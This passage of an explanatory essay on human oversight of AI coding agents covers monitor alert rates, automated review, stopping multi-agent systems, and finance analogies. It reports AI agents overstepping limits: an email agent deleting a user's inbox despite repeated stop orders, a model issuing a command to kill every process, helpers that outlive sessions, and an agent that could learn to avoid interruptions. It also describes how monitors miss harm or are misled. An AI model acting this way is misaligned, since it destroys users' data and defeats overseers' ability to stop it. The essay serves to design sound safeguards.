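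Even at 9% of turns, up from 5%, people interrupt only a small share of actions, because each turn contains several. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, reports an average of around ten actions per prompt. At that rate, interrupting 9% of turns means stepping in about once every 110 actions.

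The reasons for interrupting are also inconclusive. In Anthropic's February data, people interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections 32% of the time, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much 17% of the time. Neither category shows how often a person stopped something harmful. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that the default settings push new users towards manual approval. Users who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the tool enough to keep using it.

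So the data make it unlikely that experienced users simply stop watching, but they don't show that these users catch more mistakes. To find out, researchers would have to compare how many harmful actions new and experienced users stop, as well as how often each group interrupts.

Later figures suggest that manual approval has become even less common. Anthropic reported in August that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed, though this measure isn't directly comparable with the February one. From 14 August, new sessions on several plans ran by default in auto mode, which replaces most prompts with an automated check. Since then, users whose sessions lack manual approval may simply have kept the default setting.

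People still seem to make most of the larger decisions. In the study of 400,000 sessions, they made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Supervising the plan makes sense when there are too many steps to inspect, but the test agent's mistake was in a step that no plan would have mentioned.

### Agents that ask for help

The agent can also decide when to involve a person. In the February data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic also analysed 500,000 completed turns to find out why Claude stopped. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Other reasons included unclear requests (13%) and the need for approval before an action (11%).

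The agent asked more often on hard tasks, which suggests that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. But the figures don't show whether it asked at the right moments, and Anthropic warns that it may also ask unnecessary questions. Claude itself sorted the stops into categories, because privacy limits kept the researchers from reading the sessions.

This method works best when the agent can tell that it is uncertain. The server agent was right to ask its question at 10:04, because only the developer or the accounts team could say how refunds should work. The test agent had no uncertainty to report. It made what Anthropic elsewhere calls an honest mistake, in which an agent treats a shared resource as if it existed only for tests. Training agents to ask more often would help when they are unsure, but it would also lengthen the queue described earlier and might still not lead the test agent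 to ask the question that mattered.

### What sampling can and cannot find

Random sampling doesn't depend on the agent's uncertainty or a monitor's judgment, so it can reveal problems that both miss. It is good at finding common faults. If 5% of actions are faulty, a random sample of 100 will contain five of them on average, and has less than a 1% chance of containing none.

Random sampling usually misses rare faults. If agents take 10,000 actions a day and one is harmful, a supervisor who reviews 100 at random each day has a 1% chance of seeing it. They would find one harmful action about every 100 days, usually long after the damage. Sampling high-risk actions more heavily improves the odds, but then the supervisor depends on whoever decides what counts as high risk.

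### A hundred false alarms for each real one

A monitor can examine all 10,000 actions. Suppose that it flags 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. With one harmful action a day, it produces:

*real alerts: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99 a day*

*false alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 = about 100 a day*

Harmless actions far outnumber harmful ones, so a person who opens an alert has about a 1% chance of finding real harm, even though the monitor classifies 99% of actions correctly. Catching every harmful action would prevent one more miss every 100 days and leave the number of false alarms unchanged. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce false alarms to ten a day.

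In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median time for the best prompt was 33 seconds. At that rate, 101 alerts take nearly an hour. If each needs a five-minute investigation, they take more than eight hours. Another problem is that someone who has dismissed 99 alerts has good reason to expect the next one to be false.

The person's judgment then limits the combined catch rate, and a better monitor wouldn't raise it much. If reviewers recognised only 13.6% of the dangerous actions that the monitor flagged, as in Anthropic's experiment, the combined rate would be 0.99 × 0.136, or about 13%. The true figure should be higher, because a prompt marked as an alert would probably get more attention than an ordinary permission request.

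### Fewer alerts

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three severity tiers, which reserve interruptions for the actions that matter most. The system runs and logs routine, reversible actions. For medium-risk actions, it notifies the person and allows a short time, such as 30 seconds, to cancel. It blocks high-risk or irreversible actions until the person decides.

Tiers can greatly reduce the load. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions it sampled from its public programming interface appeared irreversible. At that rate, 80 of the 10,000 daily actions here would be irreversible, and a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of them would raise less than one false blocking alert a day. The risk is that a harmful action ends up in the wrong tier. "Delete test data" sounds routine, and if the system had put it in the middle tier, the developer, who left a question unanswered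 for 14 minutes that morning, would have had 30 seconds to notice it.

Grouping combines alerts that have the same cause. If one agent runs the same harmless script 40 times, the supervisor makes one decision rather than 40. If the 100 false alarms came from 12 such causes, grouping would cut the number of decisions by almost nine-tenths without discarding any alert. But a group must not hide differences between its alerts. If a group of requests to "clear old records" covers 39 temporary folders and the shared database, a supervisor who approves it for the folders may also approve it for the database without noticing.

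A second check filters the alerts before a person sees them. When Anthropic tested this in Claude Code's auto mode, a quick first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real cases in which the agent had gone too far. A slower second stage then rechecked everything the first had flagged, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If an agent took 10,000 actions a day, one of them harmful, the second stage would reduce daily false alarms from about 850 to 40, but there would be a miss about every six days instead of every 15. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

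The table shows the results of applying each of these measures separately to the original 1% monitor. The figures assume the 12 causes above and a second check with the same proportional effect as Anthropic's.

| Arrangement | False alarms a person handles each day | Harmful actions that reach the person |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 100 | 99% |
| Alerts grouped by cause | 12 groups | 99%, if the group doesn't hide the action |
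| Only irreversible actions interrupt | About 1 | 99% of those in the right tier, none of the others |
| Second check | About 5 | 88% |

With the second check, about one alert in six is real, which gives the supervisor a reason to read them. But the check also misses another 11% of harmful actions. Whether it is worth using depends partly on how many harmful actions the supervisor would have approved without proper review when faced with 100 alerts.

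Automated review can greatly reduce how often an AI agent interrupts its user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative internal snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, an area with restricted access where actions need no approval. A separate agent reviewed the other 720, approved 713 and denied seven. The coding agent found a safer way forward after four of the denials and stopped for the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

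The reviewer also denied 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent had gone too far. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the system as a guarantee of security, because adversarial tests sometimes misled it into approving commands. The reviewer checks only requests to act outside the sandbox, so supervisors need other safeguards for what happens inside.

Repeated denials of an agent's actions can be a sign that a person should look. Claude Code's auto mode passed control to the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. This is a sensible trigger because one blocked action may be a false alarm, but a series of them suggests that the agent's approach to the task conflicts with the rules.

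### Monitors that read the whole run

Checking actions one at a time would miss the invoice case, because the harm comes from the actions in combination. A trajectory monitor instead evaluates an agent's whole sequence of actions to assess where it is leading.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a monitor that the company added after a model designed for very long tasks took unwanted actions during internal use. OpenAI also paused access to the model. The monitor looks for signs that a run is bypassing a user's limits or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the run and may let it continue if the alarm was false.

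Pausing the agent is better than a simple alert because the agent can't add to the damage while the person catches up, but each false alarm also stops useful work. OpenAI says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since tuned the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions. As the second-check figures show, this kind of tuning can make the system miss some real problems it would otherwise have caught, so the miss rate needs measuring again afterwards.

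OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved before. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. These results are encouraging but hard to assess without the numbers. The replays didn't always reproduce the original behaviour, and a test on known failures is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would catch new ones. The severity judgments are also open to dispute. In one missed case, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine. The command timed out and the outcome was mild, but a supervisor would want to know about the attempt.

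Hossain and colleagues took a narrower approach and had their monitor track which data each file came from. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations in their tests. When they also let it block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The monitor reports "unknown" when its record is incomplete, rather than presenting missing evidence as a sign of safety.

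When several agents are working, reading one run in full may not be enough. Inside a helper agent's session, an instruction from the agent that launched it can look like a request from the user. Anthropic therefore checks the work when one agent hands it to another and again when the result comes back. These checks cover delegation, but the test agent and the server agent never delegated anything to each other. A monitor would have had to read both runs and the history of the database to see why the bug seemed to be gone.

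A monitor that checks actions before they run slows the agents, but it could have prevented the deletion. A monitor that reads the record a minute later couldn't have saved the database, but it could still have stopped the server agent from relying on it. If an action can't be undone, only the earlier check can prevent the loss.

### Who supervises the monitor?

Adding a second monitor helps less if both make the same mistakes. Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful actions will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones. Monitors built on the same model as the agent seem especially likely to share its errors. The blog post *AI to AI code reviews* (2026) reports that AI reviewers left fewer comments on code from their own vendor's product than on code from another vendor's. This is weak evidence of shared blind spots, since fewer comments could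 also mean fewer unnecessary complaints.

A monitor can also repeat the agent's mistakes if it relies on what the agent tells it, for example that a database is only for tests. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that its classifier judges the action itself, not the agent's justification for it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, however, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. This suggests having the monitor find risky actions and ask the person whether they meant to allow them.

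A monitor does create a new awareness problem, because the supervisor now sees alerts instead of the agents' actions. When there are no alerts, the agents may be behaving or the monitor may have missed something. Bainbridge raised this problem long ago when she asked who notices when the alarm fails. After months without alerts, the supervisor may also know too little about the agents' work to judge a serious one.

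The problem is easier to manage at the higher level, though, because a team can test a monitor far more often than it can test a person. The team can plant 200 known harmful actions in a safe copy of the system, count how many the monitor flags, and repeat the test after every update without tiring anyone. Searching unflagged actions for misses would be impractical, because in the earlier example the monitor misses only one harmful action every 100 days, among a million actions. Planted tests cover only failures that somebody thought of, so random samples and incident reports are still useful.

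Having people review every approval request wouldn't necessarily keep them aware of what the system is doing either. The testers were asked to review each dangerous command, and they approved 86% of them. Replacing that kind of review with a tested monitor gives up less than it seems to, provided supervisors use some of the time they gain to stay familiar with the work.

### When to interrupt

The timing of advice can affect whether people think for themselves. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), 17 people searched for targets from a simulated drone in virtual reality. A coloured marker showed an AI assistant's assessment of each object, and participants had 2.5 seconds to answer. In some blocks the assessment appeared immediately and was right 78% of the time. In others it appeared 0.9 to 1.6 seconds later and was right 90% of the time.

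When the AI was right, people were 87.1% accurate with the instant advice and 90.3% accurate with the delayed advice. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 50.2% and 61.1%, respectively. Baker and colleagues conclude that instant advice led to blind compliance, while the delay gave people time to form their own impression.

That is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. The slower assistant was also more accurate, so the effects of speed and accuracy can't be separated. Some participants may have answered before the delayed advice appeared, so it couldn't have misled them. The paper also reports that simulated teams of eight recovered completely from wrong delayed advice but not from wrong instant advice. However, the team members never met, because the researchers combined individual answers afterwards. Making a choice in 2.5 seconds is also very different from reviewing a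 database command. At most, the experiment supports testing a design in which an alert shows the evidence first and the monitor's verdict a little later.

It also matters what the person is doing when the alert arrives. Mitchell and colleagues note that people don't easily switch from quick, automatic judgments to careful analysis in the middle of a task. An alert that arrives mid-task may therefore get a quick judgment when it needs a careful one. Non-urgent alerts can wait for a natural break, such as the end of a file review, as long as the break comes soon enough:

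*time until the break + time to understand, decide and act < time left before irreversible harm*

In the example, suppose a monitor flags the deletion at 10:09. The developer needs seven minutes to respond, and the job that overwrites the backup runs at 10:40, so they must start by 10:33. The website agent finishes at 10:12, which gives the developer a natural break 21 minutes before that deadline. Waiting for the break is reasonable if the monitor pauses the test agent until then and keeps the other agents from relying on the database. If the backup job were due at 10:17, the developer would have to start by 10:10, so the alert would have to interrupt them before the break.

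## Stopping a system with many running parts

At 10:31 the developer with three agents learns that the team's orders are gone and has until 10:40 to save the backup. Closing the test agent's window may not be enough. Suppose the agent had launched a helper to retry failed payment checks, and a scheduled job will repeat the whole test run at 10:35. A complete stop then has seven steps:

1. Decide the scope. The test agent and its helper must stop, and the server agent must stop relying on the database. The website agent can carry on.
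2. Find every running part, including the helper, which has no window.
3. Block new work by cancelling the 10:35 run.
4. Halt current work by interrupting the test agent and its helper.
5. Deal with actions already sent. A deletion may keep running inside the database after the agent that ordered it has gone.
6. Withdraw credentials, in this case the right to delete shared records.
7. Confirm that nothing still runs.

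The order depends on what is happening. If records are still disappearing, the developer should start with the credentials and look for the helper afterwards.

### Where the steps fail

A stop command may cover less than the supervisor thinks. OpenClaw is an open-source agent program that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, typing "/stop" in the chat aborts the session's work, clears its queues and cancels all its active helper agents. The software command "chat.abort" leaves the helpers running unless it names a particular run. A third command cancels the helpers but keeps queued follow-up messages unless the caller asks to clear them. A supervisor in a hurry is unlikely to remember these differences.

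Helpers can also outlive the agent that launched them. Cloudflare's *Agents SDK adds background sub-agents and a unified turn entry point* (2026) describes helpers that keep working after the turn that started them has ended. In OpenClaw, helpers also continue when their parent finishes normally or times out. By default, OpenClaw allows five levels of helpers and up to five active children per session, so a full tree would contain 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 helpers. Only eight run at once by default, and the rest would wait. If a supervisor halted those eight one by one, waiting helpers would take their places, so the supervisor has to block new work first.

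Even the list of running agents may be incomplete. OpenClaw stops counting a run as active if it has recorded no end for that run after two hours, or after a longer configured limit. This clears dead runs from the list, but it could also remove a helper that is still working.

Software designed to survive crashes may undo a deliberate stop. If a developer forcibly stops a helper on Cloudflare's platform, it restarts the next time another program calls it. OpenClaw automatically resumes recently interrupted helpers when its central program restarts, even if someone killed that program outright. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, quotes a similar rule for Anthropic's Cowork. If the computer is asleep when a scheduled task is due, Cowork runs the task once the computer wakes, so closing the laptop only postpones it. These features are useful because most interruptions are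 accidents, but a deliberate stop has to leave a record that the recovery software checks before it restarts anything.

Halting current work may take more than one command. Anthropic's Claude Code has one key combination to cancel the current work and another, pressed twice within three seconds, to kill background helpers. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* tells users to ask the agent to kill background processes, which is a weak safeguard if the agent is the problem.

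The stop command can also get stuck in a queue behind the work it should stop. *The stop() command*, from the documentation for tl-elliptec, software that drives small motors, describes a stop message that bypasses the queue for this reason. But once the motor has received a command to move to a set position, even this message can't interrupt the move. It can interrupt only continuous motion and a few maintenance routines.

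Stopping an agent doesn't stop or undo many of the actions it has already started. The agent can't recall an email it has sent, and a payment may go through after the agent has stopped. For each action, the supervisor needs to know whether the request never arrived, is still being carried out or has finished. A supervisor who repeats a payment without knowing this may pay someone twice.

Withdrawing credentials may not work immediately either. Many services issue access tokens that remain valid until they expire, even if an administrator has disabled the account. The agent may also have passed a copy of its token to a helper.

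The last step, confirming the stop, needs evidence from outside the agents. OpenClaw reports an incomplete cancellation as an error, with counts of the helpers that stopped and those that didn't, and warns that an acknowledged request doesn't mean all cleanup is immediate. The database's own record of writes is better evidence, but silence can mislead. Suppose a hidden helper writes at random, once every ten minutes on average. The chance that it writes nothing for *t* minutes is:

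*e*^(−*t*/10)

If the helper is still running, a developer who watches from 10:31 until the backup job at 10:40 has a 41% chance of seeing no writes. Reducing that chance to 5% would take half an hour of watching. The developer doesn't have that long, and should block all writes to the database instead of waiting to see whether any arrive.

### The email agent of February 2026

Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta Superintelligence Labs, ran into several of these problems in February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that this had worked for weeks in a test inbox, but in her real inbox the agent started deleting emails.

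Yue's screenshots, as Willison describes them, show that at 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01 and ordered it to stop at 6:02 and again at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one to delete everything from before 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a later message from her saying the agent stopped only when she killed all the processes on the computer.

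All these accounts rest on Yue's own posts and screenshots. They are good evidence that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone, but they differ on the extent of the damage. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while Goldman says Yue lost her entire inbox.

Yue explained that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier conversation to free up space, and that this lost her original instruction. Compaction doesn't explain why her later messages failed. The release notes for *openclaw 2026.2.24* (2026), a version numbered for the day after her post, list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" among new phrases that trigger a stop. Earlier versions may have passed her orders to the model as ordinary conversation. The notes don't mention her case, so the connection is only likely.

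In current versions, an ordinary message reaches a working agent the next time the software calls the model. Some optional settings hold the message until the run ends. With those settings, an order to stop that the software didn't recognise as a command would reach the agent only after it had finished deleting.

The limit on what the agent could do was a sentence in the conversation, which the agent lost during compaction. If the email service had blocked the agent from deleting anything, the limit would have survived, and it would have worked at 6:01, before Yue reached the computer.

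### Five ways to stop an agent

The ways to stop an agent differ in how much a supervisor has to know before using them.

| Method | What it stops | What it can miss | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent's next step, while keeping its memory | Commands already running, and helpers outside the pause | Work that other agents are waiting for |
| Process termination | The program itself | Work on other computers, and automatic restarts | Unsaved work and half-finished changes |
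| Credential withdrawal | Access to a service, even by unknown helpers that use the same credential | Other credentials and tokens that are still valid | Other people's tools that share the credential |
| Network isolation | Contact with anything outside the isolated area | Damage inside the area, and jobs already sent out | The supervisor's own connection and the flow of logs |
| Permissions that expire | All access that nobody renews | Anything the agent does before the expiry | Good work, if renewal fails by mistake |

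Pausing is the easiest option to reverse, so it suits a supervisor who only suspects a problem. Termination is better if the program ignores a pause. Both require the supervisor to find every agent, whereas withdrawing credentials directly restricts access to the resource that needs protection. For example, the developer could make the orders database read-only for everyone except the person restoring it, without knowing how many helpers exist.

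An agent whose permissions expire loses access by default unless something renews them. In 1989, the computer scientists Cary Gray and David Cheriton described a version of this for computers that share files, and called the temporary rights leases. If leases last ten minutes and the supervisor stops renewing them, the agent keeps its access for five more minutes on average and ten at most. At 2.5 actions a minute, the everyday rate given earlier, that allows up to 25 more actions. Leases are useful against problems that build up gradually, or when the supervisor can't reach the system, but they wouldn't have stopped the test agent from emptying the database in under a second.

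Short leases also create work. Twenty agents with ten-minute leases need 120 renewals an hour, and at 30 seconds each, that would occupy a supervisor full-time. Teams will therefore automate renewal, perhaps on the condition that no alerts are open. If the program renews leases regardless of what the agents are doing, the permissions never expire. If it crashes, every agent loses access at about the same time.

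The database has to enforce the lease's expiry, because an agent may not notice it. An agent that pauses at 10:29 with a valid lease and resumes at 10:45, after the lease has expired, may carry on as if it still had access.

### When stopping does harm

A halted system is in a safe state if it does no further harm. Stopping every program doesn't guarantee this, because a database change may be half finished or a stopped agent may still hold the only write key.

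Stopping only some of the agents can be worse than stopping none. Suppose the online shop uses one agent to find double charges that have no recorded refund, a second to pay the refunds and a third to record them. If the supervisor halts only the third, the first keeps finding the same double charges and the second keeps refunding them. With a search every ten minutes, a customer who is owed $40 could receive six extra refunds in an hour.

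The best order for stopping depends on what has gone wrong. If the agents' results are sound, the supervisor can stop the search agent first and let the other two finish what they have received, so that every payment gets a record. If the search agent is producing false results, the agent that pays has to stop first. When agents depend on one another in a circle, no order is right, so the team needs to choose stopping points in advance, such as the moment when a refund has been both paid and recorded, and build the agents to be able to halt there. The snapshot method described earlier can show whether any messages are still in transit between them.

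The agents that keep running also need to be told about the stop. If the website agent is waiting for code from a halted server agent, it may treat the silence as a fault and write its own version or launch a replacement agent. Some duties can't lapse, so if an agent was watching for fraud or controlling a cooling system, a simpler system has to take over before the agent stops.

### The five-second pause of 2010

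On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, an event known as the flash crash. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), the official account by staff of the two US market regulators, devotes much of its analysis to the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index traded on the Chicago exchange CME. A large automated sale of these contracts began when traders were already nervous and buyers were few. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, began passing contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but together they bought only about 200 more than they sold.

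By then the price had fallen more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 pm an automatic safeguard called Stop Logic halted trading in the E-mini, because further trades could have set off a cascade of price falls. Traders and their programs could still enter, change or cancel orders. Trading resumed five seconds later, and the price steadied and soon began to rise.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause led to the recovery by giving buyers time to come in. CME had an interest in this explanation because it was urging regulators to adopt similar pauses elsewhere. Buyers might have returned at that price anyway, so the order of events alone doesn't show that the pause caused the recovery. But regulators' data fit CME's account. According to FIA, the futures industry's trade association, CFTC staff found that the gap between buying and selling prices quickly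 returned to normal after the pause.

Five seconds is too short for a person to investigate anything, so the pause mostly gave other programs time to recalculate and place new orders. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might not be enough after major news. It would not be enough for a supervisor who needs seven minutes to understand a problem and act. If agents resume automatically after five seconds with the same instructions and false information, they will probably make the same mistake. A pause for agents should last until a person or an independent check has confirmed that the cause has been fixed.

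Stops also did harm that afternoon. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell shares had programs that withdrew automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation. Each pause protected the firm that used it, but together they removed many of the buyers. Unlike the futures exchange, which had stopped everyone at once and kept accepting new orders, the firms stopped separately while the market kept trading. According to the regulators' report, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their value moments earlier, and some shares sold for a penny.

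### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost control of its order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the Securities and Exchange Commission's settled order against the firm, Knight had meant to replace an old, unused function called Power Peg with new code on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. A flag on certain orders started the new function on the seven updated servers, but on the eighth it started Power Peg, which no longer registered when an order was complete and so kept trading.

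The router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight eventually lost over $460 million, or about $10 million per minute of the fault.

In the developer's case, detection took most of the time. At Knight, senior staff saw unusually large positions building up in one account when the market opened, but understanding them was harder. The account collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from, and the monitoring screen fell behind and didn't show the limits. Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent 97 emails that named Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

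The technology team searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Power Peg then started on those servers too, and the losses grew. The SEC doesn't describe what the staff believed, but they had probably misread the system state and blamed the new code. Returning to the previous version is often a sensible response to a bad update, but here the incoming orders still carried the flag that started the faulty function in that version.

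Knight's technology staff could have disconnected the router without diagnosing the fault. The SEC found that they lacked the clear guidance they needed on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Disconnecting the router would have hurt the business, because it handled at least 1% of US share trading and customers were relying on it. But with losses of $10 million a minute, even a 10% chance that the router was at fault would have justified giving up about $5 million of business to disconnect it for five minutes. The staff didn't know those figures at the time, which is a good reason to work out such a threshold in advance.

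An automatic limit could have blocked the orders far sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, but hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have crossed its limit within the first second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group, so it knew how to build such a control.

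The two cases favour stopping the system automatically and letting people diagnose the problem afterwards. Stop Logic halted the futures market without identifying why prices were falling, while Knight's staff looked for the cause first and made the problem worse. But two famous failures can't show how often automatic stops would interrupt harmless work. Trading is also unusually easy to limit, because a program can measure every order in shares and dollars.

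A circuit breaker is a rule that halts activity when a measured limit is crossed. A circuit breaker for agents would need a separate limit for each kind of harm. For example, a team might suspend an agent's access if it tries to delete more than 1% of a table's records in a minute. The breaker would have to count the records before the command runs, unlike Knight's monitoring screen, which showed positions only after the trades had gone through.

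### Circuit breakers and kill functions today

US stock markets now stop for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, unless the fall comes late in the day. At 20% they close until the next trading day. These halts are long enough for people to think. Markets used the 7% halt four times in March 2020. Under a separate rule for individual shares, trading in a share stops for five minutes if its price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its recent average.

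CQG's *Introduction to the CME Globex Velocity Logic* (2023) describes a safeguard CME has added that reacts when a price moves too far within a set time. For several kinds of contract, it pauses the whole group of related contracts and the options on them. This takes account of dependencies, which the firms' separate pauses in 2010 did not. The exchange can do this because it knows which contracts belong together, but supervisors of AI agents rarely have a comparable list for their systems.

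In the United States, brokers with direct market access must have controls that block erroneous or duplicate orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. This rule was in force when Knight failed, and the firm had reviewed its compliance. According to the SEC, the first review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

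The European Union goes further. Since 2018 it has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function, which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every market they use. Firms must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client each order came from, which Knight's staff couldn't do. The kill function covers only unexecuted orders, so the firm still has to deal with trades it has already made.

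### Agents with nothing to gain from avoiding a stop

All these mechanisms depend on the system not resisting them. An agent that learns from rewards might come to avoid interruptions because they keep it from earning more. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong examined this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016).

One of their examples is a robot that can either sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside, which is more valuable. It often rains, and then a person has to stop the robot and bring it back in. Suppose a box from outside is worth 1 point, a sorted box is worth 0.6, and the person interrupts half of the trips. A robot that averages the points it earns values a trip at 0.5 and stays indoors. The interruptions, meant to protect the robot from the rain, have taught it to avoid the more valuable job.

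Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it still learns what would be best without interruptions. The interruption must replace the agent's next action, and must not work as a punishment. They showed that a common method called Q-learning has this property under certain conditions. Q-learning keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of how much reward will eventually follow if the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each step it moves that estimate towards:

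*reward now + γ × the highest Q available in the next situation*

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The calculation uses the best action available next, even if a person forces the agent to do something else. For the robot standing outside, the best action is to carry a box, worth 1 point. A trip therefore keeps nearly its full value however often the person intervenes, and the robot gains nothing from avoiding the person. A related method, Sarsa, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so interruptions bias its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong showed how to change Sarsa to remove this bias.

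The result doesn't carry over directly to several learners. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), El Mahdi El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that interrupting one agent changes what the others experience. If a person often stops one robot in a corridor, a second robot that nobody interrupts may learn that the corridor is blocked. El Mhamdi and colleagues showed that agents can avoid this bias if each observes the actions of all the others and uses a suitable learning rule. If each agent observes only its own actions, Q-learning alone isn't enough, and the agents also need to know when any of them has been interrupted so that they can exclude those experiences from their learning.

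Several assumptions behind these results don't hold for current AI agents built on language models. The proofs require a learner that repeatedly tries every action in every situation, which nobody would allow on a production database. Most language-model agents also don't update their models while they work, so the test agent would learn nothing from being stopped at 10:31 unless its developer later used the record for training. The developer could then remove interrupted runs from the training data, much as El Mhamdi and colleagues propose.

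The theory also covers only what an agent learns from interruptions. A language-model agent may conclude from its instructions that a stop would keep it from finishing the task, even if nobody has interrupted it before. The theory also assumes that the interruption works, but Yue couldn't rely on her phone to interrupt her agent. The agent had lost one instruction and apparently didn't treat her messages as commands, which was enough to make the interruption fail without any motive to resist.

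The point about several learners is useful even when the agents aren't learning. When one agent stops, the others find missing files and unanswered messages and adapt to them within the same run. A clear notice that a person stopped the agent helps the others decide what to do.

### Doubts about kill switches

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that lets their overseers halt them in a safe state. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without people, and that occasional monitoring leaves regulators without the tools to oversee agents and intervene where necessary. The duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, so there is little experience of how they work in practice.

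An adviser writing on Mondaq, a site for legal and business commentary, argues more directly against kill switches. The adviser used to recommend a kill switch and a human in the loop for every agent, but now considers this "impossible in the very scenarios that need it most", because the most advanced agents are too opaque and too fast for a person to understand in time, and they interact with too many unknown systems. The adviser proposes instead that machines monitor the agents and give people warnings they can act on.

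Knight's 45-minute failure supports part of this argument, because staff had the authority to disconnect the router but couldn't work out what was happening quickly enough to use it well. But a stop doesn't always require that understanding. The futures exchange's safeguard applied a preset rule, and a database can refuse mass deletions without anyone following the agents' reasoning. The argument therefore applies much more strongly to a button that a person has to decide to press than to automatic limits.

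Agents that act through other organisations' systems are harder to stop. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many hands problem", in which responsibility for an agent is spread among the companies that build and deploy it. The power to stop the agent may be spread just as widely. If the server agent had sent refund requests to a payment company, the developer could halt the agent, but only the payment company could hold the refunds. The developer would need to have arranged this with the payment company beforehand, including whom to call and how quickly the company would act.

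## Slowing actions down and undoing them

A payment company can hold back a refund only until the refund is final. Designers can give supervisors more time by delaying when an action takes effect or by making the effect reversible. Neither method requires anyone to watch more closely, so both help even with actions that take less than a second.

### Five ways to gain time

| Method | Example | Time it buys | What it costs |
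|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | An agent may change 20 records a minute | Ruining a table of 6,000 records takes five hours | A legitimate update of the whole table also takes five hours |
| Spending cap | An agent may spend $500 a day | The loss stops at $500 until the next day or until a person raises the cap | Good work stops at $500 too, perhaps halfway through an order |
| Staged release | New code goes to 1% of customers for an hour, then to everyone | An hour in which 99% of customers are safe | Every good release is an hour late, and two versions run side by side |
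| Work on a copy | The test agent gets its own copy of the orders | All the time until someone merges the copy into the original | Storage, merging and a review of the differences |
| Waiting period, or hold | Deletions become final after 48 hours | 48 hours | Wanted deletions also wait |

Rate limits help most when an agent is very fast. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted that many of a developer's files. With a limit of 20 files a minute, the same deletions would have taken 40 hours. But the limit has to count files or records, because a single command can empty a whole table. It also has to cover the whole database, because if each agent has its own limit of 20 records a minute, an agent with nine helpers can change 200 records a minute.

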